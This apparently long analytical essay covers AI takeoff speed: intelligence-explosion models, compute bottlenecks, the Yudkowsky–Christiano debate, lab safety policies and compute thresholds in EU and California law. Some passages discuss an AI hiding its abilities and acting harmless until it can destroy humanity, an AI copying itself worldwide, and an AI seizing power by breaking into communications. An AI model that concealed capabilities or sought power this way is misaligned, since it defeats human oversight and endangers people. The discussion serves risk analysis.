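Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability returns are 3.45.

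| | Estimated returns | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

The simulations draw 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

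The capability estimate depends on few tasks. To estimate how research work is spread across long tasks, Tadepalli used the tasks that take people more than four hours, and METR had measured times for only fifteen of them. If he includes every task over one hour, the share of work automated by each doubling falls from 60% to about 30%, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4, which is still above 1 but by a much smaller margin.

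The efficiency estimate is a weighted average of four rates. Used alone, these rates would give returns from about 0.1 to 1.4. The lowest rate counts only innovations that help equally at every scale. That is probably too strict even for fixed hardware, but a company that stopped buying chips would lose some of the gain from methods like the Transformer, which help more at larger scales. The baseline is only 7% above the threshold for an explosion, so even a small loss of this kind would prevent one in the model.

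Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute for training new models and running experiments, though it includes the inference compute that runs AI researchers. He describes experimental compute as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Other omissions could make the model understate the likelihood of an explosion. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, and AI never fully automates research in the model.

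### Can more thinking replace experiments?

If researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works, a million extra researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how much this matters by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and research labour. If σ is 2, companies use about 2% more compute per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

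When σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a lack of compute, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as in the standard model. When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits the pace of research however many researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

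Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) of 2.58. But the largest models also grew over this period, so researchers may have needed bigger experiments to learn anything useful about them. When Whitfill and Wu use the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute, σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

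Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends on how they calculated the price of compute. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the drop crosses the threshold that their own theory treats as decisive.

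Being slightly below the line may not matter much, however. Tom Davidson makes this point in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply to an earlier version of the bottleneck argument from Epoch AI. He calculates how fast software could progress if AI labour became unlimited while compute stayed the same. If compute and labour have equal weight in research, the top speed is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's:

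| σ | Origin of the figure | Top speed compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Low end of estimates from other parts of the economy | 2 times |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing, the example Epoch AI used | 5 times |
| 0.83 | Low end of Davidson's own range for AI research | 30 times |
| 0.87 | High end of estimates from other parts of the economy | 100 times |
| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, with different compute prices | 300 times |
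| 1 or more | | no limit |

If software progress could never exceed five times today's pace, that limit might prevent a fast takeoff, but a limit of 300 times would hardly help. Davidson thinks any limit below ten times is implausible. He argues that unlimited superintelligent researchers could improve every part of the process, design much better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. He gives little weight to figures from manufacturing because a washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Those figures also describe more workers rather than smarter or faster ones, and they come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.

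Davidson also argues that we should count the experiments researchers can run rather than the compute they have. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and that better software doesn't increase their number because the largest models grow along with the experiments. Davidson replies that software progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments as the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute.

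This is his best argument, but it doesn't quite fit the case of fixed hardware. Although training runs grew faster, the total supply of compute and the number of researchers were also growing. That growth may have kept progress going despite the shortage of large experiments. His case for small experiments is also weaker if some innovations work only at scale.

Davidson thinks a compute bottleneck probably wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion early on, but could well stop it after several orders of magnitude of progress. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He based this range on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought published the piece as a rough research note.

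### How much room is left?

A 100,000-fold gain is possible only if today's software is that far from its limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that current models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, which gives some reason to think it might be. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings. If nothing got in the way, those doublings would take about 19 months in the standard model's accelerating case and about 19 years in the case based on chess.

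If the same factor applies to training compute, a company that matched the efficiency of human learning could train models as if it had 100,000 times as many chips. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, that would remove more than four-fifths of the reducible loss. Software might also learn more efficiently than people do, although Jacob Cannell thinks the brain's learning algorithm is already near the best available.

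The comparison with people also leaves out that children are born with brains that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and that they learn by acting in the world among other people. A model might need similar advantages to learn as efficiently, and researchers may not be able to supply them by rewriting code.

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling on an intelligence explosion, some of them very distant. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. An AI that needed the energy of more than one star would have to wait a very long time for it. Silicon chips may fall far short of the best possible computers, but this matters less for a software-only takeoff, because software can't change the chips it runs on.

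The remaining three are more relevant to fixed hardware. Neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms, so an AI could perfect them and still be well below what its chips allow. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills, however well the AI learns from it. Or the process may stall early because the AI that starts it isn't good enough to find the next improvement. Ord criticises the common assumption that an explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence.

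Data will probably limit progress more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research is similar, since an AI can change some code and measure the result. Biology, by contrast, often requires slow and expensive experiments on living things. In an intelligence explosion, AI could therefore become much better at AI research before its other abilities caught up, at least until it found better ways to learn from less data.

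### What AI has done for AI research so far

AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is speeding up the company's work but that fully autonomous self-improvement is "not there yet".

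AI can write most of the code without making research several times faster. If programming took half of a researcher's time and AI eliminated that work, the researcher would at most double their output. AI also makes mistakes that people have to find. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

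To work out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues add up two effects of better software on further progress. The direct effect is that earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The effect through AI labour is that better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in software efficiency increases the speed of improvement by more than 1% in total. In the standard model, the direct effect is 1 − β and the effect through AI labour is λ, so the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

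They then calibrate the condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. By their calculation, AI research could keep accelerating without more people or compute only if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the actual gain has been about 9% per point, which speeds up research but not enough to sustain the acceleration.

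The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough. Two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" in a note on the work (METR, 2026) and say that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible. The return also seems to be rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

This result is compatible with Tadepalli's, even though nearly half of his simulations explode. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, when people still do much of the research. Tadepalli calculates what would eventually happen if capability and efficiency kept responding to research effort as they have in recent years. The feedback could be too weak to cause an explosion today but become strong enough once AI can do more of the tasks. It could also become strong enough and then weaken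 as experiments or data ran short. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't settle which of these will happen unless we already know the form of the equation.

Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. But even complete records would come from companies that were buying more chips every year. No leading laboratory has automated its research and then stopped adding hardware, so all the evidence of acceleration so far comes from periods when both software and hardware were improving.

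## Does danger begin at a fixed level of capability, or with a lead over others?

Faster research brings every level of capability closer and widens the leader's margin over slower rivals. People who worry about AI disagree about whether the level or the lead matters more.

Both opinions came up in 2021, when Yudkowsky debated takeoff with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual one. In the discussion that followed on LessWrong, one reader compared Yudkowsky's picture of AI to a steam locomotive with a missing part. People can push it along at 1 km/h, and once somebody fits the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h without ever cruising at 20. Another reader replied that the history of real steam engines supported Christiano's view, because the early ones could only pump water and engineers took a long time to build one that could move its own weight.

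A third commenter then imagined Yudkowsky answering that the first general AI systems will be pathetic compared with later ones, but so were the first nuclear bombs. What those bombs could do depended on nuclear physics, not on how they compared with later bombs.

### How sudden was the atomic bomb?

The first nuclear test, in 1945, released as much energy as about 22,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba released the equivalent of 50 million tons, over two thousand times more. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed a city, even though it was about as weak as the first test compared with the Tsar Bomba.

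Explosives had been improving slowly for centuries before nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of that trend in energy per kilogram, but hardly an advance in energy per dollar. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, an early 200-kiloton weapon cost about $25 million to make, while 200 kilotons of TNT would have cost about $21 million. This rough comparison leaves out the cost of developing the bomb and of everything in a conventional bomb except the explosive.

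*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost of killing people with firebombs and with nuclear weapons. Firebombing cost perhaps $10,000 per death, and a nuclear weapon killed about 100,000 people, which would have cost about $1 billion with firebombs. The nuclear weapons made during the war were competitive with firebombing even including the cost of the Manhattan Project. By 1950 the stockpile had grown to over a hundred weapons, and nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper.

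So the physical threshold was sudden, but the military advantage took about five years to build up. A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky thought energy per dollar was the wrong measure. In his opinion, the physical possibility of an explosive about a million times as energy-dense as TNT determined the world's strategic situation. That seems right about the long run, but in 1945 the United States had only a few atomic bombs, and its ordinary bombers could already burn down cities.

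AI may not have a threshold of this kind. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* attributes the jump in explosive power to the change from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources of very different sizes with nothing in between, and finds no obvious equivalent in AI. But people who knew only chemical explosives wouldn't have seen a reason to expect a jump in bombs either. *uncontrollable super powerful explosives* compares today's debate to an argument among such people about what the Sun implies. They could see that the Sun released far more energy than gunpowder, but they had no theory of how it worked. Human intelligence is like the Sun in this comparison because it proves that general intelligence is possible but doesn't show whether machines will reach it in a jump.

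Another commenter thought the suddenness had more to do with cost. A laser's physical advantage over other light sources is at least as large as a nuclear bomb's over TNT, yet the first laser wasn't very useful. Researchers could build a poor laser cheaply and improve it. The Hiroshima bomb used roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so its designers had a strong reason to get it right the first time. AI resembles both, because developers run many small experiments but few of the largest training runs. If a dangerous ability appears only in the largest models, the small experiments may give little warning.

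### The slightly weaker system that comes first

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues that we will have very powerful AI before we have incredibly powerful AI. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled over a one-year period. Doubling currently takes about 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

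If he is right, companies, armies and police forces will already be using systems nearly as good as the first superintelligence when it arrives. Arguing against Yudkowsky's scenario in 2023, Cannell made the related point that each year without a sudden takeoff raises the capability an AI would need to overpower humanity. A system that could have overpowered humanity in 2020 might fail once millions of people use AI to check software, detect fraud and design drugs.

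Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly weaker system would probably exist before the dangerous one, but he doubted that it would help, because it might come only two hours earlier. *Foom & Doom 1* also describes a takeoff too sudden for the rest of the world to adopt the intermediate versions. A predecessor that never left one laboratory would be no use to anyone else.

Even with years of warning, people may not be allowed to use the technology they have. Yudkowsky thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car, because cars need government approval and an attack doesn't. Robotaxis have since begun to operate in some cities. That weakens the example more than the argument, because attackers don't need the permission that defenders often need from a regulator, an employer or a court.

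An AI might also hide what it can do. In a hypothetical from Astral Codex Ten, an AI has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months, and expects to need 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to act harmless for a year. Yudkowsky added that concealment has its own threshold, since an AI that can hide only 95% of its plan has good reason to wait until it can hide all of it. If an AI hid its abilities this way, the weaker system would exist, but the people relying on it would have misjudged it.

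Yudkowsky objected more generally that 95% of a technology need not have even 10% of its effect. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but no spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few changes could greatly improve those abilities. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee to a firm that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, and are unlikely to leave such an easy gain untouched.

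Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, gave another reason to expect gradual effects. People will fill in for whatever an AI can't yet do, so a system missing one ability can still be useful. This answers the locomotive comparison well, but only for work that people and AI do together. An AI acting alone and in secret would still need every necessary ability itself.

The two sides also disagreed about whether AI's history contained such jumps. Yudkowsky's favourite case was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He recalled that expert forecasters had given it only a 20% chance of winning. Readers found that two forecasting sites had put its chances at about 65% just before the match, but by then AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that if Go programs kept improving at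 their recent rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo's victory surprised people who relied on that trend, though people watching DeepMind had a few weeks' notice.

### Is revenue evidence of a slow takeoff?

One commenter who favoured the slow view proposed a way to test it. On the slow view, AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Suppose that on the fast view, explosive growth could begin at any annual revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal probability for each of the six factors of ten in that range. If revenue reaches $1 billion without explosive growth, two of the six have been ruled out. That outcome had a probability of 2/3 on the fast view and 1 on the slow view, so the odds should shift towards the slow view by a factor of 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5. At $100 billion, four have been ruled out and the factor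 is 3.

Revenue has since passed that mark. In August 2026 The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion, and Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion. By this test, someone who started at even odds should now assign the slow view a probability of about 75%.

A reader who expected a fast takeoff rejected the test. He thought superintelligence would come from a different kind of AI, so his view implied nothing about how much language models would earn. This is a fair objection to the arithmetic, but the first commenter answered that if ordinary AI transforms the world first, the new kind will have to contend with that transformed world. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so by Christiano's measure there is still nothing to observe.

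### The village idiot and Einstein

How long AI stays useful but beatable depends partly on how widely human abilities vary. In 2008 Yudkowsky used a chart that placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein along a line, with the last two almost touching. He argued that we think of the gap between a dull person and a genius as enormous because people are nearly the only minds we compare. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, some people infer from this that if the human range is narrow, getting an AI across it will also take little work, and progress around the human level will seem very fast.

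That further step has held up poorly. One reader applied it to OpenAI's models by treating GPT-2 as roughly equal to a chimpanzee and GPT-4 as somewhat above the village idiot. This implied an AI Einstein within about a year of GPT-4, which he found very unlikely, and no such system appeared in that time. Yudkowsky later agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that crossing it had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, in 2024.

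Some readers thought Yudkowsky had conceded too much. They took the chart to show only that we can learn little about how far intelligence can go from differences between people. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had been wrong about the time needed to get from one human level to the other, but hadn't changed his mind about how much room there is above Einstein. The time it takes to move between two human levels doesn't show how far intelligence can go beyond them.

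The slow crossing may also be peculiar to language models. They learn from human writing, so they quickly become about as good as the people who wrote it, and going further requires better training data or new methods. Another explanation is that they make up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge. A person improves much more from a thousand games of chess than a program does. One commenter objected that developers have hardly tried to make programs learn from few games, because it is so easy to have them play more games against themselves. Another pointed out that growth in METR's time horizons had not slowed when developers began to rely less on larger pre-training runs. If these two explanations are right, a future AI that learned as people do might still cross the range quickly.

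A wide human range gives defenders several years in which AI is useful but not overwhelming, but we can't infer from it where any particular danger begins. The skill needed to design a dangerous virus may lie well within the human range, because some human experts already have much of it. An AI could reach that level long before it matched Einstein at physics.

### Which attacks can defenders with similar AI stop?

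Computer security is a promising case for defenders. If an AI can find flaws in a program, the program's makers can run an equally good AI on the code before they release it. Starting early matters a great deal, and so does thoroughness, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and the defender independently finds each with 99% probability. The chance of finding them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Users must then install the repairs, and a hospital with old equipment may take months to do so. Similar AI on both sides therefore helps defenders most with new software and least with old systems that people rarely update.

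Biological attacks are harder to stop with intelligence alone. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the delay came from bureaucracy. Trials and manufacturing also take time. Suppose infections double every five days and a vaccine needs 100 days to reach people. Without other measures, infections would double twenty times, an increase of about a millionfold. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour instead of a day would reduce infections by only about 12%. Stockpiled masks and better ventilation would prevent more infections, but people have to prepare them before the attack.

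For this type of harm, the danger depends on how many people have the system as well as on what it can do, so giving everyone equal AI can make matters worse. Suppose each person with a system that can design a plague has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it for an attack in a given year. With a hundred such people, the chance of an attack that year is about 10%, and with five thousand, an attack is almost certain.

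Nuclear weapons are different because a country can't reliably stop a large missile attack, even if its own missiles are just as good, but it can deter one by threatening to retaliate. Equal strength then prevents an attack but doesn't enable either side to survive one. Deterrence requires an attacker that others can identify and that has something to lose. A government usually meets both conditions, but a small anonymous group or an AI that has copied itself to computers around the world may not.

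The size of the lead matters most when somebody tries to seize power. A company, general or AI that wants to rule has to overcome everyone who resists and then keep them subdued. It will probably need surprise or luck against opponents with similar AI and resources, but with far better AI it may be able to predict their plans, break into their communications and win over their allies. Cannell's point about the rising threshold applies well to such attempts, provided the defenders' AI takes their side. It applies much less to a virus, since having better AI doesn't make a person's body harder to infect.

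### When four months becomes a decisive lead

A lead can be measured in time or in capability, and the two can come apart. If the leader improves at a rate r and a follower reaches each level a time τ later, then at a steady pace

gap in capability = r × τ

According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the frontier advances about 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index. A follower four months behind the leader is therefore 14 × 1/3 ≈ 4.7 points behind. If both progressed ten times as fast and the follower was still four months behind, the gap would be 140 × 1/3 ≈ 47 points. That is more than the roughly 41 points between GPT-4, which scored about 126 in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026. The follower would still reach every level only four months after the leader.

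The gap would take a little time to open. Suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough at research to speed up progress tenfold, and the follower gets the same benefit when it reaches that level four months later:

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 11.7 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 2.3 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 35.0 | 3.5 | 36.2 |
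| 4 | 46.7 | 4.7 | 46.7 |

After that, both move at the same pace and the gap stays at 47 points. If the leader reaches a limit, the follower catches up within four months.

The tenfold acceleration is an assumption, and current estimates suggest that the feedback from AI research isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. In comments on the 2021 debate, Christiano expected progress to be about twice as fast when AI did most of the research, and to accelerate from there. At twice the speed, the four-month gap is about 9 points. It's also uncertain whether a point means the same at 200 as it does at 150. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Christiano's slightly weaker system still comes first, but after a large acceleration, the gap between it and the system it has to face may no longer be slight.

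The follower might shorten its delay by copying. To keep the gap below 5 points at ten times the speed, it would have to stay within about twelve days of the leader. That might be possible if the leader sold access to every new model, since rivals could train on its answers, or if somebody stole the model. A leader that used its best systems only for its own research would be much harder to copy.

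Whoever holds a very large lead may still choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and for some years afterwards it had more bombs than the Soviet Union and better means of delivering them. Some people, including John von Neumann, favoured attacking first. The government didn't, and a war would have devastated Europe. This is reassuring about that government in that situation, but it is weak evidence about how an AI, or a ruler who expected to win without a war, would act.

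### Thresholds and leads in company policy

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, is based mostly on fixed levels of ability. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Neither standard mentions what rival models can do.

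*Path to Astra* (September 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. About seven months earlier, OpenAI had taken the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at High, the next level down. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Although the threshold is a fixed level of capability, restricting access can also give trusted defenders a lead over attackers in finding flaws.

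The 2025 version of the framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm once people can get the same ability elsewhere. A competitor's release can therefore affect how strictly OpenAI has to guard a model, but not whether that model counts as Critical.

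Anthropic's policy used to depend more heavily on fixed levels. In *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, Greenblatt criticised an earlier version for setting those levels too far apart. One security standard had to suffice until just before AI could substantially help state weapons programmes or dramatically accelerate overall AI progress, which he considered extremely high bars. He thought AI that could do more than an entry-level researcher's work could already speed up research a great deal, and that the risk might grow considerably if a less careful developer obtained it. Thresholds in general have this weakness, because danger can rise steadily between two of them while the required safeguards stay the same.

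Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Reaching a dangerous level of capability is therefore no longer enough to make the company stop. Anthropic still uses capability thresholds, and in June 2026 it judged that its latest models had not crossed the one for novel chemical and biological weapons.

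The best argument for the change is that a pause by one of several equal developers may achieve little. The others will reach the same level within weeks or months, and the most cautious company will have given up its influence over what happens next. If any of the leading models could help design a virus, stopping one leaves the rest available. But if three companies are within a month of each other and all follow the rule, none of them will pause, however dangerous their systems become. The lead condition therefore fails when many people have a system whose absolute level of capability is already too high.

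Pausing makes more sense when one developer is clearly ahead. A company with a four-month lead can stop for up to four months before its rival catches up, whether progress is slow or fast. If AI had also made safety research ten times as fast, the company could do more than three years' worth of it in those four months.

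## What does each view imply for limits on hardware?

OpenAI and Anthropic judge how dangerous a model is mainly by testing it, which they can do only once it exists. A government that wants earlier warning needs something it can measure in advance, and training compute is the obvious choice. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of an explanatory note to the European Union's AI Act, points out that developers must allocate compute before training a large model, so they can tell early whether it will cross a threshold. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs, so a rule based on compute would also affect almost no one else.

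Such a rule works only if larger systems are more dangerous. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain that this requires the worst risks to come from the most capable models and a model's performance to depend directly on its training compute. If both are true, a government can watch the most dangerous projects by watching the largest clusters. It can also limit how many copies of a model anyone runs.

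### Thresholds in law

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, consolidated text of July 2026). The provider can contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

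California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, who must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

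Neither law stops anyone from training a larger model. Both use compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

Both laws also lean towards the relative view of danger. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model poses a systemic risk if it is among the most advanced of its time or has an equivalent impact, and that the models covered may change as society adapts. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But they made a concession to the absolute view when they found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

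### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. It doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold, and the two views of danger imply opposite changes.

Suppose a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 was just dangerous enough to need oversight. If software efficiency triples each year, a developer can build an equally capable model in 2026 with a ninth of the compute, or about 10^24 FLOP. A government worried about that level of capability should lower its threshold ninefold. A government that wants to cover only the leading developers should raise its threshold to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP if their training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. After two years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 180.

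When a law sets its threshold in dollars, the compute a model needs to reach it rises as hardware gets cheaper, without any amendment. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also argued that regulators who rely on compute thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with over twenty times as many parameters.

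More recent models support her. Epoch AI lists estimates of training compute beside scores on its Capabilities Index:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Above Europe's threshold? | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | yes | no |
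| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | no | no |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute, yet only GPT-4 exceeds the European threshold. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the three recent models are too close to rank with confidence. But errors in those estimates wouldn't change the comparison between Kimi and GPT-4.

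Specialised models are even harder to catch this way. Pilz and his co-authors note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of Europe's threshold. They think similar tools could be crucial in developing biological weapons.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that compute may be most useful as an initial filter for models that need closer evaluation. This is a reasonable answer to Hooker when the filter catches a harmless model, because the developer can then show that the model is harmless. It is a weaker answer when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, since nobody may be required to test it.

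### Cheaper for everyone, better for the leader

Pilz and his co-authors offer a simple model of what happens as developers learn to use compute more efficiently. They combine hardware and software into one quantity, compute efficiency, which is the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute. It can rise quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

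Higher efficiency makes a given capability cheaper, so more people can train a model that has it (the access effect). It also lets a developer train a more capable model on the same budget (the performance effect). If efficiency rises a hundredfold, a capability that cost $100 million costs $1 million, and a developer who still spends $100 million gets what would once have cost $10 billion.

The largest investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and everyone else reaches them later. The basic model rests on three assumptions: budgets stay constant, everyone can use the new methods, and people can use only AI models they trained themselves. In practice, the largest investors have increased their spending and may keep their best methods secret, both of which widen their lead. Their lead narrows when companies sell or give away access to their AI models.

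If danger depends on an absolute level of capability, the access effect matters most, because it determines when someone careless or malicious can first afford the dangerous capability. The leader will have a better system by then, but it may not help. Pilz et al. point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

If the danger comes from one developer being ahead of the others, the performance effect matters more, because it gives the largest investor abilities that nobody else has. Even a small advantage can be worth a lot where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in financial trading or a lawsuit. On this view, the access effect may make the world safer, since it gives the leader's opponents better AI.

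The leading developer's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised over 99% of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more compute has little left to gain at that task. Smaller developers can then catch up. That would reduce the risk of one company dominating, but it would be dangerous if the task were designing a weapon, because smaller developers could do it too.

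How soon a capability spreads depends on how fast efficiency rises. If efficiency grows by a factor r each year, a capability's cost falls a hundredfold in ln 100 ÷ ln r years. For a capability that costs $100 million to train today, some published rates of software progress give these times:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
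|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At the slowest rate, a government has about four years to prepare before a $1 million budget is enough. At the fastest, 60-fold, it has just over one year, but that rate covers only catch-up progress. Software improvements also seem to help small machines less, so the last steps towards a $10,000 run could take longer than the times in the table. However, the table doesn't account for hardware getting cheaper, which would shorten those times. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, the cost at the slowest rate falls to $1 million in 3.2 years rather than 4.2.

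### Do small budgets catch up?

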